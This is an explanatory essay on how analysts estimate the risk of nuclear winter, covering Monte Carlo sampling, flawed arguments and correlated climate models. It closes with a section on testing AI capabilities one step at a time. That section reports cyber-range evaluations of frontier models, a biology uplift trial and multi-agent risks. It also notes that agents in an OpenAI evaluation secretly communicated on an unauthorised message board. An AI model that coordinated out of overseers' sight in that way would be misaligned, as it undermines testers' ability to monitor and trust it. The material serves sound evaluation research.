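Thresholds, saturation and correlated errors soon make a chain too complicated for a formula, so researchers use Monte Carlo sampling instead. A computer draws a fuel load, a soot yield and every other uncertain input from ranges the researchers have chosen, then calculates the harvest. It repeats this thousands of times with new draws. The share of trials in which the harvest fails is the estimated probability of failure.

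With 10,000 trials, an outcome whose probability in the model is 1 percent will usually occur in 0.9 to 1.1 percent of them. The number of trials therefore rarely matters as much as the ranges chosen for the inputs and the correlations between their errors, which a program ignores if it draws every input separately.

A detailed climate model is far too slow to run 10,000 times. Researchers can instead do a few dozen perturbed-parameter runs, which vary settings such as the size of the soot particles or the rate at which rain removes them. They can then fit a fast statistical formula, called an emulator, to the results and use it to estimate what the model would produce at other settings. The emulator can be used in thousands of trials, but it reproduces the model's errors, and if it is fitted to too few runs, it may show a gradual change where the model has an abrupt one.

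For some inputs, such as how many weapons a government would fire, there is little to measure, so forecasters have to ask experts for a range or choose one themselves. The resulting probabilities look just as precise whether the ranges came from laboratory measurements or from guesses.

The committee proposed studying the links separately at first. Researchers comparing models of one link would find the lower and upper bounds of its output, and those comparing models of the next link would all start from prescribed inputs within that range. This would stop uncertainty from passing along the chain and show how much each link adds. Forecasting hunger, however, would require recombining the links. If four links each have an independent twofold error, multiplying their upper bounds gives 16 times the central estimate, whereas the typical combined error is a factor of 4. Separate bounds also don't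 show which high values occur together, as with fuel and plume height.

### Published estimates

Denkenberger and Pearce (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally*, used Monte Carlo sampling to judge whether it is worth preparing foods that need little or no sunlight. They took values from the literature and used wide error bounds where they found none. One input was a yearly chance of about 1 percent that a regional nuclear war, a large eruption or another disaster would cut the world's food production by 10 percent. They put the expected deaths from such a shortfall at about 500 million, which implies an average of about 5 million deaths a year.

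Denkenberger and Pearce calculated that each day of delay in preparing the foods would lose between 100 and 40,000 expected lives, and that preparation with training would save between 1 million and 300 million. Despite these wide ranges, the estimates support preparing, because even at the upper bound of 400 dollars per life saved, preparation would cost far less than donors typically pay to save a life in a poorer country.

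The figure of 500 million deaths depends heavily on how governments respond, as do the death tolls in the 2022 famine study. If countries kept trading and rationed food, a 10 percent shortfall might kill far fewer people than Denkenberger and Pearce assumed.

In *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2017) considered only a full-scale nuclear war. They assumed that such a war had about a 0.3 percent chance of happening each year, and that its smoke would have a 20 percent chance of causing mass starvation in the United States. Multiplying the two gives a 0.06 percent chance of mass starvation each year, or about 3 percent over 50 years if the risk stays the same. They estimated that saving an American life with these interventions would cost at most 20,000 dollars, compared with the millions typically paid. Even if that estimate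 were dozens of times too low, the interventions would still cost less per life saved than is typically paid.

The dispute about soot is harder to sample, because the two sides' estimates hardly overlap. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, also from the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the amount of soot from each city explosion as uncertain instead of choosing a side. It predicts that cooling of at least 1 °C over land would affect farming significantly, and cites crop results in which cooling of 1.5 °C reduces available calories by almost 10 percent. But it concludes that a good human response could prevent famine in all but the most severe cases.

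Any such estimate depends on how the forecaster combines the two teams' assumptions about fuel. With a soot yield of 20 grams per kilogram, those assumptions give about 6.5 Tg and 0.14 Tg of soot for a war with a hundred small bombs. The ordinary average is 3.3 Tg and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is only about 1 Tg, but neither team expects either amount. It seems better to give each team's value a probability and run both. If each gets 50 percent, half the trials will show almost no cooling and half will show a serious effect, which represents the disagreement more accurately than a single moderate forecast.

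Pearce and Denkenberger (2018), in *A national pragmatic safety limit for nuclear weapon quantities*, asked how many weapons a country could use before the resulting nuclear winter harmed the country itself. They set every unknown to an optimistic value instead of sampling from a range. If a given number of weapons would harm the country even then, it would also do so under less favourable assumptions. This method works only if it is clear which value of each input is optimistic. It isn't clear for organic matter in the smoke, because simulations suggest that it makes the first year colder but may make later years milder.

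### The chance that the argument is wrong

Monte Carlo trials vary only the numbers a model contains. The 1985 calculation of ozone loss left out smoke, so varying its inputs could not have shown that smoke from a small war might thin the ozone layer for years.

The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test shows how much harm such an omission can do. The bomb exploded on 1 March 1954 with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Its designers had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which accounted for most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

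Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the case to argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a study estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study's argument is flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

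A flaw may lie in the background theory, the model or the calculations. A mix-up of units in calculations, for example, destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter. Research on retractions of biomedical papers gives a rough idea of how common serious flaws are. It estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true share of flawed papers is probably higher, because many are never retracted.

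A longer argument has more places for a mistake. Ord and colleagues describe a safety study for a particle collider that needed about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. Physicists had in fact relied on the Earth's long survival in their safety argument, overlooking that nobody could have observed a universe in which the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before other researchers noticed the gap and corrected for it.

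*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same objection from a lawyer's point of view and mentions a physicist who spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate that small is of very little use unless the argument for it is almost impossibly reliable.

Nuclear winter estimates are rarely so extreme, and the correction matters less for moderate probabilities than for near certainty on either side of the dispute. Suppose an argument about a war's climate effects has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and severe cooling has a 30 percent chance if the argument is unsound. If the calculated chance of severe cooling is 20 percent, the correction raises it to 22 percent. But it would raise 0.1 percent to about 6 percent and lower 99 percent to about 85 percent.

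This method is weakest in estimating the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest number to estimate, and the 30 percent used for it in the example is invented. The formula is better for exposing overconfidence than for producing a final probability.

If each of eight links in a chain independently has a 5 percent chance of omitting something important, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one does. Adding a ninth link for fertiliser would fix a known omission, but the new link could contain a mistake of its own.

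## How much does agreement between models show?

A mistake in a model is easier to find when someone else has built another model of the same thing. But if several climate models forecast the same cooling after a nuclear war, their agreement is evidence for the forecast only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Similarly, someone who reads the same election result in five newspapers learns little from the last four if all five copied it from one news agency.

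### How many models are five models worth?

Suppose n models forecast the same quantity. Their errors have the same standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The error of their average forecast then has the variance

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For independent models, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The n related models are therefore worth only

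n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Statisticians call this the effective number. Five models whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, a sixth related model would raise the effective number only from 1.47 to 1.50. If the forecaster gave it enough weight in the average, a sixth model whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise the effective number to about 2.5, which is more than any number of related models could achieve.

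The average of related models also looks more accurate than it is. If the errors of five models each have standard deviation σ and correlate at 0.6, their forecasts scatter by only about 0.63σ, because the shared part of the error moves them all together. A forecaster who assumed the errors were independent would use that scatter to estimate the error of the average at 0.28σ, but the actual error is 0.82σ, nearly three times as large.

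To calculate r, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer. They have such cases for ordinary weather and for Pinatubo, but not for a nuclear war, so they can only use the models' origins and behaviour elsewhere to judge how closely the errors might be related.

### Families of climate models

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, used a statistical method to group climate models by the similarity of their output. They compared patterns of temperature or rainfall in space and time, using runs without any outside disturbance. The groups largely matched the models' known histories. Models from the same institution were strongly alike, as were successive versions of one model and models from different institutions that shared an atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) repeated the work for the next generation of models and found that models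 from the same laboratory still tended to resemble one another.

Shared code explains part of this. PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024), a brief from a Canadian climate research consortium, reports that modelling groups exchange whole components, such as an ocean or an atmosphere, or rebuild them from each other's publications. The brief describes work by Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, who traced the ancestry of 167 models and found only 12 main families.

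Models that share no code may still share errors. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019) that research groups read the same literature, borrow the same ideas for representing a process and check their models against the same data. If every group learned how rain removes particles from the same mistaken article, all their models could be wrong in the same way.

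Philosophers disagree about how much agreement between such models can show. In 2011 Wendy Parker examined several arguments for trusting a climate prediction because current models agree on it. The arguments need an extra premise, for example that at least one model in the group is probably right about predictions of this kind. She found that existing collections of models did not support such premises, so agreement alone did not justify much more confidence in the prediction.

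Elisabeth Lloyd defends a narrower role for agreement between models. She considers models that share a central causal claim, such as that greenhouse gases warm the surface, but represent clouds, oceans and much else differently. If all of them match the observations, and separate evidence supports their various assumptions, the shared claim gains support, because the match does not seem to depend on any one way of representing the rest.

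Lloyd's argument works for part of nuclear winter. Volcanic eruptions support the claim that less sunlight cools the surface, and wildfires support the claim that sunlit soot rises, so agreement between differently built models adds some support to both claims. No such evidence exists for the lifetime of 150 Tg of soot or the date of the last frost in Ukraine, so Parker's objection still applies to those predictions.

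### Eleven studies and four families

The table lists eleven studies since 2007 in which researchers put the soot from a nuclear war into a global climate model. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado develops the model CESM and WACCM, a version of CESM that extends higher into the atmosphere.

| Study | Climate model | Origin of the atmosphere | Soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and others, 2007 | ModelE | NASA Goddard | 5 and 150 Tg |
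| Mills and colleagues, 2008 | WACCM | NCAR | 1 and 5 Tg |
| Stenke and colleagues, 2013 | SOCOL | ECHAM (Germany) | 1–12 Tg, including 5 |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | WACCM | NCAR | 5 Tg |
| Pausata and colleagues, 2016 | NorESM (Norway) | NCAR | 5 Tg, with organic matter |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | CESM | NCAR | Up to 3.69 Tg, from simulated fires |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | WACCM | NCAR | 150 Tg |
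| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | E3SM (US Department of Energy) | NCAR | From simulated fires |
| Ozone study of 2021 | WACCM | NCAR | 5 and 150 Tg |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | CanESM | Canada | 12–24 Tg |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 | WACCM | NCAR | 5 and 16 Tg |

Eight of the eleven studies used an atmosphere model that originated at NCAR, sometimes after years of separate development elsewhere. The other three each used a different model family. Robock or Toon also co-wrote at least five of the studies. The eleven studies therefore provide much less evidence than eleven independent models would, even about the climate alone. When Cheung and colleagues tried a model family that nobody had used for this purpose, most of their soot was gone within a year, so the earlier models had probably covered too narrow a range.

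Because Los Alamos and the university scientists used climate models of the same family, the choice of model is unlikely to explain why they reached opposite conclusions about a regional war. This suggests, as do the fuel calculations described earlier, that the dispute comes from the source term.

Most of these studies provide no evidence about the fires, because nine of the eleven teams chose the amount of soot in advance. Eight of those nine ran 5 or 150 Tg. The 5 Tg comes from the calculation for a hundred small bombs. The 150 Tg comes from an estimate that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each would put up 180 Tg, which Robock and others rounded down in 2007. Later teams kept these numbers so they could compare their results with earlier ones. This is a good reason, but an error in the amount would pass into all their forecasts unchanged.

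The formula for the effective number shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true amount of soot is uncertain by a factor of 4, that each model's cooling per teragram is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, and that the models are otherwise independent. On a logarithmic scale, the variance from the soot is (ln 4)² = 1.92 and the variance from each model is (ln 1.5)² = 0.16. If all the models start with the same soot, the correlation between their errors is

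r = 1.92 / (1.92 + 0.16) = 0.92

At that correlation, eleven models give as much information as 1.1 independent ones, so the last ten add almost nothing to an estimate of how cold it would be after a war. An estimate of the cooling from a given amount of soot can leave out the 1.92, and under these assumptions all eleven models count towards it.

In Ross's account of the National Academies review, the literature largely agreed that large amounts of smoke high in the atmosphere would cool the globe substantially, but disagreed on whether that much smoke would reach that height.

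### Two models with the same 150 Tg

In 2019 Coupe and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models for a large war. They used WACCM, a model from another family, to repeat Robock's 2007 simulation of a war between the United States and Russia. They released 150 Tg of soot over the same parts of the two countries during one week in May and compared the results with those of the older model. At the time, these were the only two simulations of this war that used comprehensive climate models.

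| | ModelE, 2007 | WACCM, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and model top | 23 layers, 80 km | 66 layers, 140 km |
| Light absorbed per gram of soot | 2.0 m² | 5.5 m² |
| Particle radius | Fixed at 0.1 micrometres | Grows to more than 1 micrometre |
| Soot lifetime | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Soot left after ten years | 19 Tg | Under 2 Tg |
| Largest global cooling | About 9 °C | About 9 °C |
| Largest loss of global rainfall | 47% | 58% |

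In both models, only 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight reached the ground during the first six months. One year after the war, their global temperatures differed by less than 0.2 °C. In both, the interiors of the northern continents cooled most and the Asian summer monsoon weakened drastically.

This close match in temperature is less impressive than it looks, because two differences between the models offset each other. WACCM's soot blocked more sunlight, but its surface cooled less for each watt lost, so the two models gave nearly the same temperature for the first 18 months. Coupe and colleagues also attribute much of the early similarity to the size of the disturbance. When the ground loses most of its sunlight, a climate model would have to be badly wrong not to show severe cooling. The models' agreement that a nuclear winter would follow therefore adds little to what basic physics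 already implies.

Agreement on an unexpected detail is stronger evidence. In the first winter, both models showed parts of Scandinavia and the seas north of Eurasia as warmer than normal, though the Arctic still averaged below freezing. The hot soot had strengthened the winds around the pole, and these winds drew in mild air from the Atlantic. A model could easily have shown severe cooling without this warm patch, so the shared pattern is better evidence that the two models respond similarly to hot soot.

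The differences grew with time. From the second to the fifth year, WACCM was 1 to 2 °C colder than the older model. Then its larger particles fell out of the atmosphere, and by the end of the eighth year it was 1.5 °C warmer. The choice of model therefore affects the forecast of when farming could recover, but not the forecast of a catastrophe in the first years.

The comparison also cannot reveal errors that the two models share. Both use a lower absorption for soot than the measured value of about 7.5 square metres per gram. WACCM's figure is more than a quarter too low, and Bond and Bergstrom found about the same shortfall in the common formulas for soot. Neither simulation treated organic carbon as a separate material, and both started with a prescribed amount of soot.

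Coupe and colleagues simulated the war only once in WACCM, because the disturbance was so much larger than natural variations. A single run is reasonable for global temperature but less so for one region's rain, where chance matters more.

### One volcano, five answers

Volcano researchers tried the same approach with more models in the Tambora exercise. They chose this eruption because nobody had measured its cloud, so the modellers could not know the answer beforehand. Every group released the same mass of sulphur dioxide on the same day, at the same height above the Equator.

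The organisers expected a fairly simple exercise and planned to use the combined result as a standard haze for later climate simulations. The models disagreed so much that the organisers dropped the plan. Some groups had entered the eruption into their models incorrectly, but the disagreement was just as large after they fixed this. Clyne, Lamarque and colleagues (2021), in *Model physics and chemistry causing intermodel disagreement*, tried to find out why the models disagreed.

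| Model | Peak optical depth | Time to fall to 37% of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| WACCM (United States) | 0.67 | 17 months |
| UM-UKCA (United Kingdom) | 0.53 | 17 months |
| SOCOL-AER (Switzerland) | 0.37 | 11 months |
| MAECHAM5-HAM (Germany) | 0.36 | 10 months |
| LMDZ-S3A (France) | 0.27 | 10 months |

At the peak, the haze in WACCM would remove about half the light from an overhead beam, and the haze in the French model about a quarter. Droplet size explains most of the difference in the first year, because many small droplets scatter more light than a few large ones. After that, the models differed mainly in how much sulphate was left.

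Clyne and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the German and French modellers' shortcut of keeping hydroxyl at a fixed level. Hydroxyl, a short-lived fragment of water, reacts with sulphur dioxide to turn it into acid. A very large eruption uses up the hydroxyl nearby, which slows the reaction, so the haze formed too quickly in the German and French models. The error grows with the size of the eruption. For one the size of Pinatubo, fixed hydroxyl still gives a realistic speed, so a comparison with Pinatubo would hardly reveal the mistake.

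Two of the models also agreed partly by accident. The Swiss and German models use the same underlying atmosphere, and their peak depths were almost identical when both groups released the gas at one place. When they spread it in a ring around the Equator, the Swiss result hardly changed, but the German one rose from 0.36 to 0.61. If the organisers had tested only one way of releasing the gas, the match might have looked like confirmation.

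Even within the tested range, models can share an error. The Finnish Meteorological Institute (2023) describes a comparison of measurements after Pinatubo with six models, three of which are closely related to models in the Tambora exercise. The models generally simulated the haze's movement around the globe well, but they put too much of it in the Northern Hemisphere. In all six, the haze over the tropics also disappeared too quickly. Without the measurements, a reader could have taken that agreement as a sign that the result was sound.

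WACCM, the model behind many of the nuclear winter forecasts, produced the thickest and longest-lasting Tambora haze of the five models. That is a good reason to run the war scenarios in the other four. It does not show that WACCM keeps soot aloft too long, since soot involves no sulphur chemistry and nobody knows which Tambora result was right.

### The National Academies' plan

The National Academies committee wants US agencies to organise its link-by-link studies as a series of model intercomparisons, in which several models run the same prescribed case. The results of each intercomparison would set the range of inputs for the next.

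| Step | Who would do the work | What they would hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons | Military and intelligence experts, through war games | A set of plausible scenarios |
| Fuel, fire and emissions | Fire scientists and engineers | Burned area, heat, soot and organic carbon |
| Rise of the smoke | Modellers of fires and the air around them | Height of the smoke, particle properties and losses to rain |
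| Climate and ozone | Climate modelling centres | Cooling, rainfall, sunlight and ultraviolet light |
| Crops and ecosystems | Existing networks of crop and impact modellers | Harvests and the most vulnerable regions |
| Food and society | Economists and other modellers of human systems | Effects on trade, prices and hunger |

The climate step would resemble the comparisons that climate scientists already run for global warming, which have produced more than 30 specialised exercises. Giving several families of models the same soot input would make the independence problem easier to study. It might also lead the weapons laboratories and the universities to run each other's cases. The plan's greatest strength is that it would examine the fires as closely as the climate, with an exercise on fuel and emissions to test the amount of soot, which nine of the eleven studies took as given.

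Fixed inputs show how much uncertainty each link adds, but they also prevent later links from affecting earlier ones. The committee's diagram of the chain includes these feedbacks as double-headed arrows.

How much this matters depends on which inputs the organisers fix. If they specify a mass of soot and a starting height, each climate model can still calculate how the soot heats the air, rises and changes the winds. If they specify a finished layer with a fixed optical depth, these feedbacks disappear. In the 2019 simulation by Coupe and colleagues, the rising motion that drives the stratosphere's circulation weakened by more than 80 percent for up to four years, which tends to keep soot aloft. A model with a fixed layer could calculate this slowdown accurately, but the slowdown could not change the layer. Volcano researchers accepted this limit when they gave every climate model the same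 haze for Tambora. This was a sensible way to compare how climates respond, but those runs alone could not show how much the models disagreed about the haze.

Other feedbacks link processes that the exercises test separately. The committee expects a nuclear war to last days or weeks, with pauses, so later attacks could start fires under the smoke from earlier ones, in air that is already cooler and more stable. Farmers who lose their harvests in the north might clear forests in the tropics, which would add smoke and change the local climate. Forest clearing is probably too slow to affect the first few years, but nobody has calculated how smoke from earlier attacks would affect later fires.

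A fully coupled exercise would run the whole chain in one model and let every link act on the others. Researchers could compare its result with a run that used fixed inputs to measure how much the feedbacks contribute. But a single model can hardly cover all the scales. Simulating a fire plume takes a grid of perhaps 100 metres, while WACCM's grid boxes were about 200 kilometres wide. Using the finer grid everywhere would require 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, times as many columns of air and time steps about 2,000 times shorter, which together would take some 8 billion times as much computing. So modellers would have to attach small fire models to a coarse global one and exchange results between them.

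Coupling would also make failures harder to trace. Testing every combination would be impractical, since six steps with five models each can form 5⁶ = 15,625 chains. The linked exercises would need only 30 models, or 90 sets of runs if each model received three different inputs. It makes sense to start with the linked exercises and then run a few complete chains, with feedbacks, where the separate results suggest that a feedback could change the answer.

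The committee's recommendation came without a budget. Daniel (2025), in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, reported on the plan two weeks after it was published and named no agency that had agreed to pay for it. Antonio Busalacchi, who presented the findings, said the problem needed "a whole-of-government approach", which is hard to arrange when no single agency is in charge. It is unclear whether any agency has funded the plan since.

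According to Ross, a project at an Austrian research institute is using an international network of crop models to study food shortages after a nuclear war. The United Nations has also appointed a scientific panel to carry out its first study since 1988 of the effects of nuclear war, and expects the report in 2027.

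## What does this mean for testing AI risks one capability at a time?

AI companies and government institutes also split feared outcomes into steps and measure how well an AI system does at each. They cannot release a virus or paralyse a hospital's computers to find out whether the system could help someone do it. Unlike nuclear winter researchers, they can sometimes also run much of the chain in a closed environment and compare the results with those of the separate tests.

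### The argument from a missing step

Suppose an attack on a company's network requires a model to break in, take control of more computers and avoid the defenders. If the model fails every test of taking control, its developer may argue that it cannot carry out the attack. The same logic applies in the earlier example of rain that removes nearly all the soot from city fires. Such arguments appear in safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and in the system cards that developers publish with new models.

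The argument fails if the attack can succeed without the step, or if a person or another program can do it for the model. The argument also requires that the model be unable to do the step, and a few failed attempts don't show that. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will still fail ten in a row about 6 percent of the time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous ability. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

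The condition about unknown flaws covers a single capability, and the one about complete attacks covers a whole chain. Meeting either is enough to make a model Critical, so OpenAI cannot place a model below that level just by showing that it fails one of them. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its coming model GPT-6 Astra, and in September it classed the model as Critical. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the level below. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to assume that a model can do a step unless they can show that it can't. But both conditions describe a model working largely alone, so a model that needs an expert's help with one step could stay below Critical even if the two together could carry out the attack.

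### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. The trial measured both performance on individual tasks and something close to performance on the whole process. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, who had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

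Three of the tasks formed the core sequence.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| All three, if we multiply the rates | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| All three, observed | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

(The rates for assembling DNA and producing the virus follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

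In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same factor applied to three independent steps, AI would multiply the chance of completing the sequence by 1.42³, or nearly 3. Cubing the ends of the interval gives a range of 0.4 to 18. In fact, slightly fewer people completed the sequence with AI than without it.

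Four successes against five do not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their pooled analysis estimated that AI changed success on the core sequence by a factor of 1.3, but the interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35, so AI may have helped or hindered. Completion was higher with AI at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

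Multiplying the success rates in the table predicts that 1.5 people with AI and 0.9 without would pass all three tasks, but four with AI and five without did. Part of the reason is that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. Allowing for this raises the predictions to 2.2 and 1.7. The rest of the gap may be partly chance, but people also differ in skill, and someone careful enough to assemble DNA correctly is more likely to succeed with the virus too. Successes at different steps can be correlated, just as errors can, and a tester who ignores this will underestimate how often someone completes the chain.

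Even the core sequence was not an end-to-end test. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants who produced the virus used ready-made DNA instead of the DNA they had assembled. The test therefore left out the risk, present in a real project, that a hidden mistake in one task would spoil the next.

The trial did examine a link that written tests leave out, which is whether beginners can get reliable help from AI models. The models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but the beginners had trouble getting good answers from them, especially about assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Newer models or more practised users might do better, so the result is a poor guide to how much AI can help now.

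### A network attack in 32 steps

Computer security is a closer comparison because testers can let a model attempt an entire attack many times. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on separate challenges and on simulated company networks. In each challenge, a model has to find a weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The attack on one of the networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours.

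In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts and an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

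If every step had the same chance of success p, and the steps were independent, the whole attack would succeed with probability p³².

| Success at each step | Success of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

By this formula, an improvement of about 2 percentage points at each step would account for the rise from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10. A tester who measured the steps separately would need hundreds of attempts at each one to detect such a small change.

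The formula also predicts how far failed attempts should get. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 should complete an average of 18 steps across all attempts and about 12 in the failed ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across all attempts, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The failures may have clustered at a few difficult steps late in the attack, but with only ten attempts, chance alone could produce a difference this large.

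### Why multiplying the steps goes wrong

An average success rate is misleading when some steps are harder than others. If 31 steps never fail and one succeeds 30 percent of the time, the whole attack succeeds 30 percent of the time. But the average success rate is about 98 percent per step, and using that in the formula gives a prediction of 49 percent.

Repeated tries have a much larger effect in the other direction. A model that gets one try at each step, with a 50 percent chance of success, would complete all 32 steps about once in 4 billion attempts. With five independent tries at each step, it would pass each step 97 percent of the time and complete the attack 36 percent of the time. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and found that models kept getting further as they approached this limit. Failure under a small budget is therefore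 weak evidence that a model can't do one of the steps.

Steps also affect one another. Information a model finds about the network early on may help it several steps later, while a mistake about the network may waste hours. A short test of one step also doesn't measure whether a model can keep following a plan for a long time. GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview both solved nearly all of AISI's longest separate tasks, but GPT-5.5 completed the 32 steps in only 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

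The same gap appears in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on separate tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the 32-step attack, where it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A developer would need to know which before arguing that a model can't complete an attack because it can't do one of the steps.

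A tester could easily blame the wrong step for a failure on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment of the kind found in power plants. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April, but AISI warned that this did not show it could not attack such equipment, because the model had got stuck among the ordinary office computers. In May the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so an argument that relied on the April failure would have been out of date within about a month.

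Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested two OpenAI models both on separate capabilities and on tasks that combine them. The table gives average success rates from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
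| Whole attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Multiplying the three separate rates gives 41 percent for Sol and 52 percent for Astra, an increase of about a quarter, but the observed success rate in whole scenarios more than doubled. Evasion hardly changed between the models, so it cannot have been what held Sol back, even though it looked like the weakest link. The comparison is rough, since there were only ten scenarios and the separate tasks were not the actual steps in them. Still, anyone who expected poor evasion to keep Astra's results close to Sol's would have been badly wrong.

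### Several agents at once

A test of one model also leaves out what other people and programs could contribute. Suppose one AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) can break into a network but cannot take control of it, while another can take control but cannot break in. Neither can complete the attack alone, but together they can. In factor separation, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the entire effect. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research institute RAND, describes a similar case in a test, where one model used the progress a different model had made on the same target, saving time and money.

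Hammond and colleagues sort such dangers into three groups in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025): miscoordination, when agents fail to work together; conflict, when they work against each other; and collusion, when they cooperate in ways that harm others. One case study is collusion between pricing programs at German petrol stations. A program tested alone has no rival to collude with, so testing each program separately could not reveal this. The report also lists risk factors such as unequal information, networks through which a failure can spread, and goals or abilities that appear only in a group.

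Testers may not know that they are testing a group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt's summary, there were about 1,200 of them, all in supposedly separate environments. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, not counting larger subgroups.

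### Trials that can be repeated, and models that change

AI testers can run the same simulated attack a dozen times. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for a better-protected network in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker. Both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. Twelve successes in 12 runs is far stronger evidence about a whole chain than anyone has for nuclear winter, though it leaves some doubt about the true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would do as well in about one series in twenty.

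A whole-chain test can also skip a link. AISI meant the models to start by compromising machines on the outside of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let them reach protected services directly. AISI now plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately, in effect adding a link test to cover what the end-to-end test missed. The error is also a reason for caution about arguments that an attack will fail because a model can't complete one step. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, and an attacker may find a way around a step that the designers thought unavoidable.

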